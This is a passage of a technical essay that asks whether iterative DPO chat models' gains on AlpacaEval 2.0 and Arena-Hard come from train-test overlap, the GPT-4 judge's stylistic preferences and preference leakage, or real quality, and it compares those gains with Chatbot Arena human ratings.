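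Different people also send the same prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 7.3% of the Chatbot Arena prompts it examined from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Counting near-identical prompts raised the figure to 9%. The rate for Arena-Hard is probably lower, since its filter drops greetings and other simple prompts.

### What each team checked

Liu and colleagues filtered Nectar for overlap with AlpacaEval 2.0, but they don't give their matching rule or the number of prompts they removed, and they mention no check against Arena-Hard or MT-Bench. Storm-7B gained most on AlpacaEval 2.0 and much less on Arena-Hard, which shares an origin with part of the model's training data. Identical prompts in the training and test sets would tend to produce the opposite result, but paraphrases of AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts may have survived the filter.

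The filter also doesn't cover the reward model, Starling-RM-34B, which had been trained on Nectar. This matters little for Storm-7B's ordinary score, because the reward model ranked answers only to the filtered prompts during Storm-7B's training. It matters more for the best-of-64 score, a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 61.6%, because Liu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B to choose among answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. The reward model may have learned from GPT-4's rankings of other answers to some of those prompts.

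Neither Snorkel AI's model card nor Wu and colleagues' paper documents a check for test prompts in the training data. Both teams used a separate third of UltraFeedback in each round, which Wu and colleagues say they did to avoid overfitting. This keeps the model from training on the same prompt in every round, but a test prompt in any of the thirds would still enter training once.

Cui and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for 13-word sequences that also appeared in AlpacaEval and a few other test sets, and removed 48 samples. They didn't check other tests thoroughly and advised users to run their own checks. A plain search of this kind can't find a match for a prompt with fewer than 13 words, and four of the eight sample prompts printed in *AlpacaFarm* are that short. Snorkel's model and SPPO therefore had some protection against overlap with AlpacaEval, but no documented protection against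 overlap with Arena-Hard or MT-Bench.

Dong and colleagues filtered their prompts and removed duplicates, but they don't describe checking them against the test prompts. Their fine-tuning data also included ShareGPT. Any advantage from that stage would already have raised the starting model's score, so it shouldn't inflate the gain from iterative DPO. Overlap also doesn't easily explain the SFR model's lead over its single-round version, which trained on Nectar with no documented filter and so probably had more exposure to both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

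Larger developers left similar gaps. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), Alibaba published results for its Qwen2-72B model on 14 public tests but reported overlap for only eight. The other six included MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

### Measured overlap

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open chat models, gives some of the best overlap figures. The Tülu team compared only prompts, and counted a test prompt as overlapping if eight-token sequences shared with a single training prompt covered more than half of it. By this rule, 46.5% of AlpacaEval overlaps with LMSYS-Chat-1M, 19.2% with ShareGPT and 18.3% with OpenAssistant 2. The OpenAssistant overlap is unsurprising, since AlpacaEval took 23% of its prompts from Open Assistant. The LMSYS-Chat-1M overlap shows why Liu and colleagues needed a filter, even though Nectar uses only part of that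 dataset.

The ShareGPT figure is harder to apply to UltraFeedback, which includes only about 20,000 ShareGPT prompts and had already been through Cui and colleagues' search. The other parts of UltraFeedback seem to overlap much less with AlpacaEval. The Tülu team dropped the ShareGPT part because of doubts about its legal status, removed overlapping prompts, and used the remaining 41,635 in their own preference data. *SmolTulu* (2024) found 1.24% of AlpacaEval, or about ten prompts, in a version of that preference data. The original UltraFeedback may have contained more, since the Tülu team had removed prompts before this count.

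These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) applies four methods to the same datasets. The first two find identical prompts and shared eight-word sequences. The third compares embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The fourth also uses a language model to check the similar prompts. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts that each method finds.

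| Training dataset | Identical | Shared sequences | Similar embeddings | Similar, with a model's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.25 | 0.00 | 46.6 | 13.6 |
| Evol-Instruct (WizardLM) | 0.62 | 0.12 | 36.1 | 5.3 |
| OpenOrca | 0.50 | 0.25 | 41.7 | 6.8 |

In each dataset, two to five of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts (less than 1%) have an identical match. More than a third have a similar prompt, but most of these matches are probably prompts of the same kind rather than paraphrases. The Tülu team also tried embeddings and found it hard to tell paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar. The last column is the best available estimate for paraphrases. UltraFeedback took only 10,000 prompts from Evol-Instruct, so that part of it should contain fewer paraphrases than the full Evol-Instruct dataset.

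At these rates, overlap could add a few points to an AlpacaEval score but is unlikely to explain most of the gains. Even if UltraFeedback contained every AlpacaEval prompt that the Tülu team found in ShareGPT, the win rate on those prompts would have to rise by about 48 points for overlap alone to explain Snorkel's LC gain of 9.3 points.

None of these sources gives an overlap rate between the training sets and Arena-Hard or MT-Bench.

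### TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues deliberately included in UltraFeedback all the instructions from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a known case of contamination. A higher TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model gives better answers if it trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, as Snorkel's model, the SPPO models and the SFR model did.

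This overlap also offers a rare way to see the effect of preference training on test prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares versions of Tülu 2, an earlier chat model, after preference training on different parts of UltraFeedback. The training pairs included answers from other models, so the overlap could help more than it would in iterative DPO, which trains a model on its own answers.

| Training prompts | Samples | Truthfulness | Following instructions |
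|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 55.7 | 45.4 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 60.8 | 45.5 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 60.2 | 50.3 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 62.4 | 48.9 |
| All parts | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

In this experiment, training on TruthfulQA's own questions lowered the truthfulness score by almost a point, while every other part of the training data raised it. The TruthfulQA run used only 811 pairs, so it may have been too short to have much effect, but FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, raised the score by 4 points with fewer than three times as many samples.

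In the last column, which includes AlpacaEval, ShareGPT's real conversations raised the score by 6.1 points. FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, raised it by 4.7 points with a similar number of samples. So most of the gain from ShareGPT didn't require prompts that resembled the test.

### Training on Arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a much larger effect on Arena-Hard. Three copies of a seven-billion-parameter base model were each fine-tuned for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, and only the share of data from Chatbot Arena differed. The rest came from a private mixture of instruction, multilingual, math and coding data. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was used to check broader ability.

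| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% multiplied the odds of winning by 3.2, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. Three rounds of training at most roughly doubled the odds for Snorkel's model, SPPO on Mistral and Storm-7B. Changing the kind of training data can therefore produce a larger Arena-Hard gain than these models made, without improving the MMLU score.

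This result doesn't transfer directly to iterative DPO, however, because it came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers in its training data. Arena battles supply answers from many models, some probably much stronger than the one being trained, so the gain may come as much from those answers as from the prompts. A model in iterative DPO learns only from its own answers. Arena-like prompts alone also don't seem to guarantee a gain, since Storm-7B's Arena-Hard score didn't rise in rounds two and three on Nectar's prompts.

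In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the choice of training prompts affected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores far less than the choice of loss. DPO on pairs built by UltraFeedback's original method raised the score by 5.7 to 8.6 points, depending on the prompt collection. With UltraFeedback's prompts, the gain was 7.2 points for DPO but 41.5 and 56.8 points for two other losses.

### Removing the overlap

No team has published a version of these models retrained without the overlapping prompts, so the effect of overlap on their scores has not been measured directly. The closest experiments involve other kinds of training. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that scores on RewardBench, a test for reward models, rose after pairs with overlapping prompts were removed and the model was retrained with the same settings. The paper suggests that many of the removed pairs may have expressed preferences that conflicted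 with the test's. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), removing passages that matched two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, from the web text used to train a base model didn't lower its scores on them. Overlap therefore doesn't always inflate a score, though neither experiment involves a chat model or a judge.

Another check, which requires no retraining, is to leave the overlapping test prompts out of the average score. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which presents a speech model, does this. It finds exact matches for eight of the 636 AlpacaEval prompts it uses, or 1.3%, and recalculates the scores without them. Anyone with the training prompts and the individual AlpacaEval verdicts could do the same for Snorkel's model or SPPO, although finding paraphrases would take more work.

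Even a careful filter usually leaves in training prompts of the same kind as the test prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a search for overlap with five tests, including the 2025 version of Arena-Hard. The search removed exact matches and prompts that shared both wording and a specific detail, such as a title or a name, with a test prompt. By design, it kept prompts that shared only a type of task. It removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, none because of overlap with Arena-Hard.

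Overlap also poorly explains differences between models that trained on the same prompts. SPPO on Mistral used the same thirds of UltraFeedback as Wu and colleagues' repeat of Snorkel's recipe, but their LC win rates on AlpacaEval still differed by 6 points.

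## Whether the gains reflect the preferences of the judge model

GPT-4 labelled many of the answer pairs used to train the reward models, and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, judges AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. If both versions overrated answers with bullet points, the reward models would learn this bias from the labels, and the chat models would learn from the reward models to write more bullet points. The chat models would then win more comparisons on both benchmarks, even if their answers were no more useful to readers.

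### Who labelled the reward models' training data

Dong and colleagues name the labeller of each of the ten datasets they used to train the SFR model's reward model. The table adds up their counts.

| Labeller | Datasets | Pairs | Share of pairs | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 40% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | UltraInteract | 161,927 | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | Three smaller sets | 24,155 | 3% | 7% |
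| GPT-3.5 | CodeUltraFeedback | 50,156 | 6% | 3% |
| People | Four sets, including Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit votes | 272,702 | 32% | 48% |

GPT-4 labelled 62% of the pairs, but this overstates its influence. Each UltraInteract pair compares a correct solution with an incorrect one, which leaves little room for stylistic preference. Excluding those pairs from GPT-4's count lowers its share to 43% of all pairs. UltraFeedback also supplies more than five pairs per prompt, because the team used nearly every possible comparison among the four answers to each prompt. Counted by prompts, people labelled about as much of the data as GPT-4 did.

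UltraFeedback also labels answers differently from AlpacaEval. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 17 models separately from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The AlpacaEval judge gives one overall preference, which may depend more on the general impression an answer makes.

Storm-7B has the most direct link to GPT-4. According to the model card of its reward model, *Starling-RM-34B*, the developers trained Yi-34B-Chat on Nectar, whose rankings come from GPT-4. They warn in the card that this probably biases the reward model. GPT-4's rankings also influenced Storm-7B directly, because Liu and colleagues took their first-round pairs from the top-ranked answers in Nectar.

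The link is harder to measure for Snorkel's model and SPPO, which both used PairRM. Wu and colleagues describe PairRM's training data as human preferences and stress that SPPO needed no supervision from GPT-4. But the official model page, LLM-Blender's *PairRM* (2023), lists six training datasets, including UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Four others contain human judgements: two OpenAI collections, Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena votes. The sixth consists of synthetic pairs.

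The page doesn't give the share of each dataset. By Dong and colleagues' counts, UltraFeedback would outnumber Anthropic's dialogues by three to one if PairRM's developers used every pair, but the dialogues would outnumber UltraFeedback by almost two to one if they used one pair per prompt. Either way, people labelled a substantial part of PairRM's data.

### Where the chain is weak

In Wu and colleagues' runs, chat models that scored higher with PairRM often did not score higher with GPT-4, so PairRM did not reliably pass on GPT-4's preferences. In the third round of DPO, PairRM rated the model higher than before, but the model's length-controlled (LC) win rate fell. PairRM also preferred an IPO model that GPT-4 scored far below SPPO.

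Learning more directly from GPT-4 also doesn't guarantee a higher score. The single-round version of the SFR model learned directly from Nectar's GPT-4 rankings and reached an LC win rate of 22.5%. The iterative version, whose reward model learned partly from people, reached 37.2% in the same evaluation. It trained on answers drawn from the current model, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

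The run with UltraRM-13B is another counterexample. Dong and colleagues indicate that this reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit votes. By their counts, GPT-4 labelled about 62% of such a mixture, the same share as in their own data. But the mixture lacks the UltraInteract pairs, whose labels are tied to correctness. If agreement with GPT-4's preferences were the main source of the gains, UltraRM-13B should have done at least as well as their own reward model. It produced a much lower LC win rate and a lower Arena-Hard score, although its stronger length bias makes the LC comparison less clear.

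Dong and colleagues also suggest that in coding tasks UltraRM-13B may prefer answers with many comments, which look very helpful but which people find useless.

### What length control leaves in

The LC win rate removes only the part of a preference that varies with length. Suppose the judge adds an amount $c$ to the log-odds whenever an answer has headings, and the tested model always uses them while the baseline never does. The regression then has no way to distinguish $c$ from the model's overall strength. Its model term becomes

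$$\theta_m - \theta_b = (\text{difference in quality}) + c$$

Setting the length term to zero leaves this sum unchanged. The same would happen with any other consistent habit the judge rewarded, such as writing lists, sounding confident or restating the question before answering it. If the habit made answers longer, length control would remove some of its effect, but headings and a confident tone add very little length.

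Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression could include features other than length. A program can count lists and headings, but a confident tone is harder to measure. A separate regression for each model would still fail if a habit appeared in all of that model's answers, because there would be no answers without the habit to compare them with. Chatbot Arena's style control partly avoids this problem by estimating one effect across all models.

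The last column estimates how strong such a preference would have to be to explain each model's whole LC gain. It gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model's style would have to win against the starting model's style if the answers were equal in quality and length. The results are approximate because the calculation uses the change in odds and treats all prompts alike. The SFR row uses the 37.2% score; using the 31.3% from the final version of the paper would lower the preference needed to 80%.

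| Model | LC win rate, % | Odds multiplied by | Preference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 17.1 → 26.4 | 1.7 | 63% |
| SPPO on Mistral | 17.1 → 28.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| SPPO on Llama 3 | 22.9 → 38.8 | 2.1 | 68% |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R | 10.2 → 37.2 | 5.2 | 84% |
| Storm-7B | 17.7 → 50.5 | 4.7 | 83% |

AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge preferred answers with lists in 69% of cases, so it is plausible that a judge's preferences are strong enough to explain the gains of Snorkel's model and SPPO. But lists alone could produce such a gain only if the starting model never wrote them and the trained model always did. The 69% also partly reflects length, since answers with lists tend to be longer. A much stronger preference, or several that add up, would be needed to explain the gain of the SFR model or Storm-7B.

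Researchers have also shown that answers with no real content can score highly on tests of this kind.

### Verdicts from other judges

If GPT-4's preferences produced the gains, the gains should be smaller under a judge from another developer. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on five models. Each row of the table shows the percentage win rates of four of the models against the fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, under one judge.

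| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large rate GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. Dubois and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own answers, but this effect is often smaller than the differences between models.

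The scores themselves are less stable. GPT-4-0613 scores 9.7 points lower with Claude 3 Opus as judge than with GPT-4 Turbo, a change slightly larger than Snorkel's LC gain. It also benefits least from the switch to Mistral Large, which gives all the other models higher scores than GPT-4 Turbo does. Both results would be consistent with GPT-4 Turbo favouring a closely related model. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also an OpenAI model, shows no such pattern.

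None of the five is an iterative DPO model, and most have scores far enough apart that a moderate bias wouldn't change their order. The table therefore supports AlpacaEval's broad ranking better than it supports any one training gain. For iterative DPO, the relevant comparison is between a model and its own starting model, as scored by a different judge.

Zhao and colleagues provide a closer test by changing the judge, because they compared DPO-trained versions of the same chat model. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4 as judge, RainbowPO kept about two-thirds of its lead over ordinary DPO. However, both models had only one round of training, and the comparison was between two trained models rather than between a trained model and the original. The Llama judge also belongs to the same family as the models it judged, so it isn't fully independent.

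### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a model can pass its preferences to a student and then favour that student when judging. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The models that had written the training answers then judged pairs of students on their answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard prompts.

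Let $a$ be a student's win rate according to the judge that taught it, and $b$ its win rate according to the other student's teacher. The preference leakage score is the average over the two students of

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

A score of zero means that neither judge favours its own student. If two students are equally good, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other's. The scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini were:

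| Link between training and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a student of the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning, judge from the same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuning, judge from an older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| DPO on the judge's choices between answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

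The DPO experiment is the closest to how the small chat models were trained. Li, Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written data. They then sampled two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them, and trained on those choices. Leakage was less than a quarter of that from ordinary fine-tuning. This makes sense because a choice between two answers carries far less information about the judge's style than a complete answer from the judge.

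Based on the DPO scores, a judge would choose its own student over an equally good one in about 51% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 54% on Arena-Hard. To explain Snorkel's whole LC gain, that rate would have to be 63%. Even if each of three rounds added the same amount of leakage, the AlpacaEval rate would be only about 54%.

The small models' recipes differ from this experiment in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Their training pairs contrast the best and worst of up to sixteen answers, which should transmit a preference more strongly than a choice between two. But most of the small models learned from a reward model with mixed training data, and the judge was a different version of GPT-4 from the one that labelled the pairs. The results for judges from the same series suggest that using a different version weakens leakage considerably.

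But an intermediate model doesn't necessarily block leakage. In the second row of the table, the judge's student wrote the training answers for a new student, and the score hardly fell. When Li, Sun and colleagues mixed the judge's answers with other training data, leakage rose with the judge's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. By analogy, PairRM's human labels would dilute GPT-4's influence without removing it.

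Smaller students showed more leakage than larger ones. Li, Sun and colleagues think small models may learn mostly recurring surface features of the training answers, such as formatting. This is a reason to be cautious about chat models of seven or eight billion parameters.

Leakage from DPO was almost three times as high on Arena-Hard as on AlpacaEval 2.0. A gain that carries over from AlpacaEval to Arena-Hard can't have come from AlpacaEval's prompts, but it may still have come from GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, since GPT-4 Turbo judges both tests. Snorkel's and SPPO's gains did carry over, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't come from the judge's preferences. A general preference of the judge is a poor explanation for Storm-7B's AlpacaEval gains in later rounds, because it should have raised the Arena-Hard score too.

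### Which features carry the preference

The judges in these experiments didn't seem to favour their students because they recognized the students' answers. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked each judge to identify its own student's answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. A small text classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers was behind an answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so the answers did contain consistent traces of their teachers.

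To test whether these traces mattered, the team had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time without changing the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
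| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Rewriting answers to remove their style (including tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation density) or their formatting roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely heavily on such features. The rewriting may also have changed the quality of some answers, but that would affect this score only if the judges rated the change differently.

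Leakage also varied by question type. It was lowest on mathematical questions, which have definite answers, and higher on programming and writing. A preference for style can more easily decide the verdict when two answers can both be acceptable.

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama more likely reflect shared preferences than an absence of leakage, because both models leaked when paired with Gemini. The leakage score measures only disagreement between judges, so it can't detect preferences they share. If every judge overvalued headings, the score would be zero even though every student that used headings gained. The low DPO scores therefore limit how much of a gain could come from GPT-4's particular preferences, but not how much could come from preferences that most language models share.

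A comparison with human verdicts avoids this blind spot. The same team collected answer pairs that people had already judged and in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 then judged the pairs too. The team calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student when people had chosen the other answer, and subtracted how often it made the opposite error:

$$\text{error bias} = P(\text{GPT-4 picks student} \mid \text{people pick other}) - P(\text{GPT-4 picks other} \mid \text{people pick student})$$

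The bias was 17.8 percentage points in favour of the students. Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict reduced it only to 15.6, so Arena-Hard's requirement that the judge first write its own solution may not offer much protection. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help. The bias was then 18.7, which doesn't fit well with the effect of removing style in the other experiment. However, Vicuna and Alpaca learned by copying answers, so the bias toward a model trained only on GPT-4's choices is probably smaller.

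Copying is also unlikely to explain the gains of the SFR and Snorkel models. Dong and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT only before the first round, and Snorkel AI trained its model only on the model's own answers.

### Preferences that people share

A reward model and a judge can agree because both rate good answers highly. If both matched careful human judgement perfectly, they would always agree, and training against the reward model would raise the judge's score by improving the answers. So a gain isn't necessarily false just because GPT-4 labelled some of the data.

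PairRM's results give some support to this argument. LLM-Blender compared several evaluators' verdicts on MT-Bench answers with people's. PairRM agreed with people 59% of the time, GPT-4 64% and random choice 34%. With only 0.4 billion parameters, PairRM achieved more than four-fifths of GPT-4's improvement over chance. Much of its agreement with GPT-4 could arise because both agree with people.

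People also like some features that a strict reader might call superficial. AlpacaEval's crowd workers, for example, favoured answers with lists almost as often as GPT-4 did. A chat model that learns to use more lists may therefore please many of its users, and lists can make instructions easier to follow. A gain deserves suspicion only to the extent that it can't be explained by better content or by presentation that readers find useful.

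In the matched-length comparisons by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 also agreed closely with people, but GPT-4 wrote all the answers, under different prompts. Those answers had not gone through several rounds of selection by a reward model. Repeated selection can favor features that GPT-4 scores too highly and that rarely appear in ordinary answers. A judge that agrees with people on average may therefore still overrate a model trained this way.

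### An experiment that could separate preference from quality

One experiment would train the same starting model on labels from different sources and then exchange the judges:

1. Have GPT-4, a model from another developer and a group of people label the same set of answer pairs.
2. Train a separate reward model on each set of labels, then use each one for three rounds of DPO with the same prompts and settings. Repeat each run several times to measure chance variation.
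3. Have GPT-4, the other developer's model and a new group of people compare every trained model with the starting model, using new prompts and answers of similar length.

The advantage of having the same labeller and judge can be measured as the average gain when the source that labelled a model's training data also judges it, minus the average gain when a different source judges it. For example, if the model trained on GPT-4's labels gained 12 points with GPT-4 as judge but only 7 with the other judges, and the other two models showed the same difference, the advantage would be 5 points.

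The remaining 7 points could still include a preference that all three sources share. To test for this, another model could rewrite the trained and starting models' answers in one plain style, as in the leakage experiments. Subject experts would then check the original and rewritten answers for errors and missing information. If the gain remained after the rewriting and the experts could trace it to better content, it would be hard to attribute to the judge's preferences.

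A first step that needs no new training would be to have judge models from several developers compare the existing AlpacaEval answers of Snorkel's model, SPPO, the SFR model and Storm-7B with those of their starting models. Li, Sun and colleagues decided against rejudging whole leaderboards because of the cost, but these models would require only a few thousand comparisons per judge.

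## Human votes and tests with known answers

Human votes and tests with answer keys don't depend on GPT-4's preferences, but both have gaps. Archived Chatbot Arena tables include ratings for several of the starting models but none of the iterative DPO models, and answer keys exist only for questions with one right answer.

### From a rating to a win rate

Chatbot Arena publishes its ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues adopted when they launched the site in May 2023. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so for models with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

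$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. In May 2024, openchat-3.5-0106, the starting model for Storm-7B, was rated 1098, and the version of GPT-4 Turbo that wrote AlpacaEval 2.0's baseline answers was rated 1250. The 152-point gap gives GPT-4 Turbo odds of $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4 to 1, so openchat should win about 29% of votes between the two.

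The next table shows the results of the same calculation for other models, using ratings from a public spreadsheet, *score 240517*, alongside each model's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Both percentages are win rates against the same version of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Arena rating, May 2024 | Expected share of votes, % | LC win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1074 | 26.6 | 17.1 |
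| openchat-3.5-0106 | 1098 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1154 | 36.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1165 | 38.0 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1246 | 49.4 | 40.5 |

All five models do better with human voters than with AlpacaEval's judge. One likely reason is that voters disagree and often ask questions that both models can answer well, which pulls win rates toward 50%. Even a real gain on AlpacaEval should therefore look smaller in Arena votes.

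### Which models have ratings

The table below adds the starting models' ratings from 12 June 2025, with 95% intervals and vote counts. These figures come from Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the Arena's table. The copy leaves out model names, but its provider, licence and date columns are enough to identify the rows used here.

| Trained model | Arena rating | Starting model, May 2024 | Starting model, June 2025 |
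|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | None found | 1074 | 1086 (+4/−5), 20,067 votes |
| SPPO on Mistral | None found | 1074 | 1086 (+4/−5), 20,067 votes |
| SPPO on Llama 3 | None found | 1154 | 1165 (+2/−2), 109,056 votes |
| Storm-7B | None found | 1098 | 1105 (+5/−4), 12,990 votes |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R | None found | None found | None found |

Of the five models, only Snorkel's appears on the Arena operators' model lists from August to October 2024, which are preserved in a code change that tianle-li-nexusflow posted as *arena-hard-leaderboard-fix*. The lists give each model's licence and maker but no ratings or votes, so they don't show whether visitors ever voted on Snorkel's model. The site's operator, now called Arena, has released its historical leaderboards as a public dataset, which could include a rating missing from both tables.

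The developers didn't run large human studies of their own. Wu and colleagues call human evaluation the standard for judging quality, but they used GPT-4 instead because human studies are hard to scale and reproduce. Liu and colleagues list reliance on GPT-4 as a limitation of their work on Storm-7B.

A useful human test wouldn't have needed many votes. In November 2023, Chiang and colleagues added nine models to the Arena and collected over 25,000 votes on them, about 2,800 each. In the 2025 table, models with roughly that many votes have intervals of about ±10 points, narrow enough to detect a 20-point gain over a well-tested starting model.

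### A close relative of Storm-7B

Starling-LM-7B-beta does have a rating. The company Nexusflow trained it from the same starting model as Storm-7B, openchat-3.5-0106, and with the same reward model, Starling-RM-34B, but used reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

Its LC win rate is 25.8%. Liu and colleagues report 17.7% for openchat and Dong and colleagues report 15.6%, so training multiplied the odds of winning by 1.6 or 1.9, depending on which figure is used. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 13.0 to 23.0, doubling the odds. These gains are about as large as those of Snorkel's model.

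The gain was much smaller with human voters. Starling-LM-7B-beta led openchat by 20 points in May 2024 and by 27 in June 2025, when its rating was 1132 (+4/−4) from 16,676 votes. A 27-point lead corresponds to odds of 1.17 to 1, so people would choose Starling over openchat, the model it was trained from, about 54% of the time.

Even Starling-LM-7B-beta's lead over openchat seems to depend on presentation. The ordinary ranking puts Starling 13 places ahead, but after style control, LMSYS's adjustment for length and formatting, openchat ranks 138th and Starling 143rd. Cherry AI gives only ranks for the adjusted results, and a five-place difference means little where so many models have similar ratings. Still, there is no sign that Starling keeps its lead after the adjustment.

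This result may not apply directly to Storm-7B, which scores almost twice as high on AlpacaEval 2.0 and was trained by a different method. On Arena-Hard, however, Storm-7B scores slightly lower than Starling-LM-7B-beta (20.7 against 23.0), so people may see less difference between the two models than their AlpacaEval scores suggest.

### SimPO on Gemma 2

Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO is the best-known small model with both a very high AlpacaEval score and a human rating. According to *SimPO*, it has an LC win rate of 72.4%, scores 59.1% on Arena-Hard and ranked first on Chatbot Arena among models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

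It isn't an iterative DPO model. Meng, Xia and Chen, in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, describe the method as offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed collection of pairs. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, ranked by ArmoRM, the reward model that Zhao and colleagues also used for RainbowPO. The loss is a variant of DPO without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

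Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and dividing by it normalizes for length, as in RainbowPO. The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. Training with this loss increases the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one until it exceeds $\gamma$.

The June 2025 table gives the following ratings.

| Model | Rating | Votes | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1206 (+3/−2) | 57,197 | 103 | 98 |
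| Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO | 1230 (+6/−5) | 10,548 | 85 | 82 |

SimPO raised Gemma's rating by 24 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so we would expect people to prefer the trained model to its starting model in about 53% of comparisons. Controlling for style only reduces its lead in the ranking from 18 places to 16. Unlike Starling's gain, this one seems to come mostly from something other than length and formatting.

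SimPO's gain in human votes is real but far smaller than its AlpacaEval score suggests. In the same table, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that wrote AlpacaEval's baseline answers has a rating of 1263, so people would choose SimPO's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's about 45% of the time. At equal length, AlpacaEval's judge chooses SimPO's answers 72% of the time, which is 27 points higher. The five models in the first table showed the opposite pattern, with people favoring them more than the judge did.

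Some of that difference may come from Gemma itself, since Google had already trained it on human preferences before Meng and colleagues began. The two evaluations also use different questions, and Arena conversations can have several turns. Still, the 0.98 correlation that Dubois and colleagues found between LC win rates and Arena ratings came from an earlier set of models and doesn't guarantee that the two agree on a model trained this way. AlpacaEval correctly indicated that SimPO was strong for its size, but not how it compared with GPT-4 Turbo.

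### Criticism of Chatbot Arena

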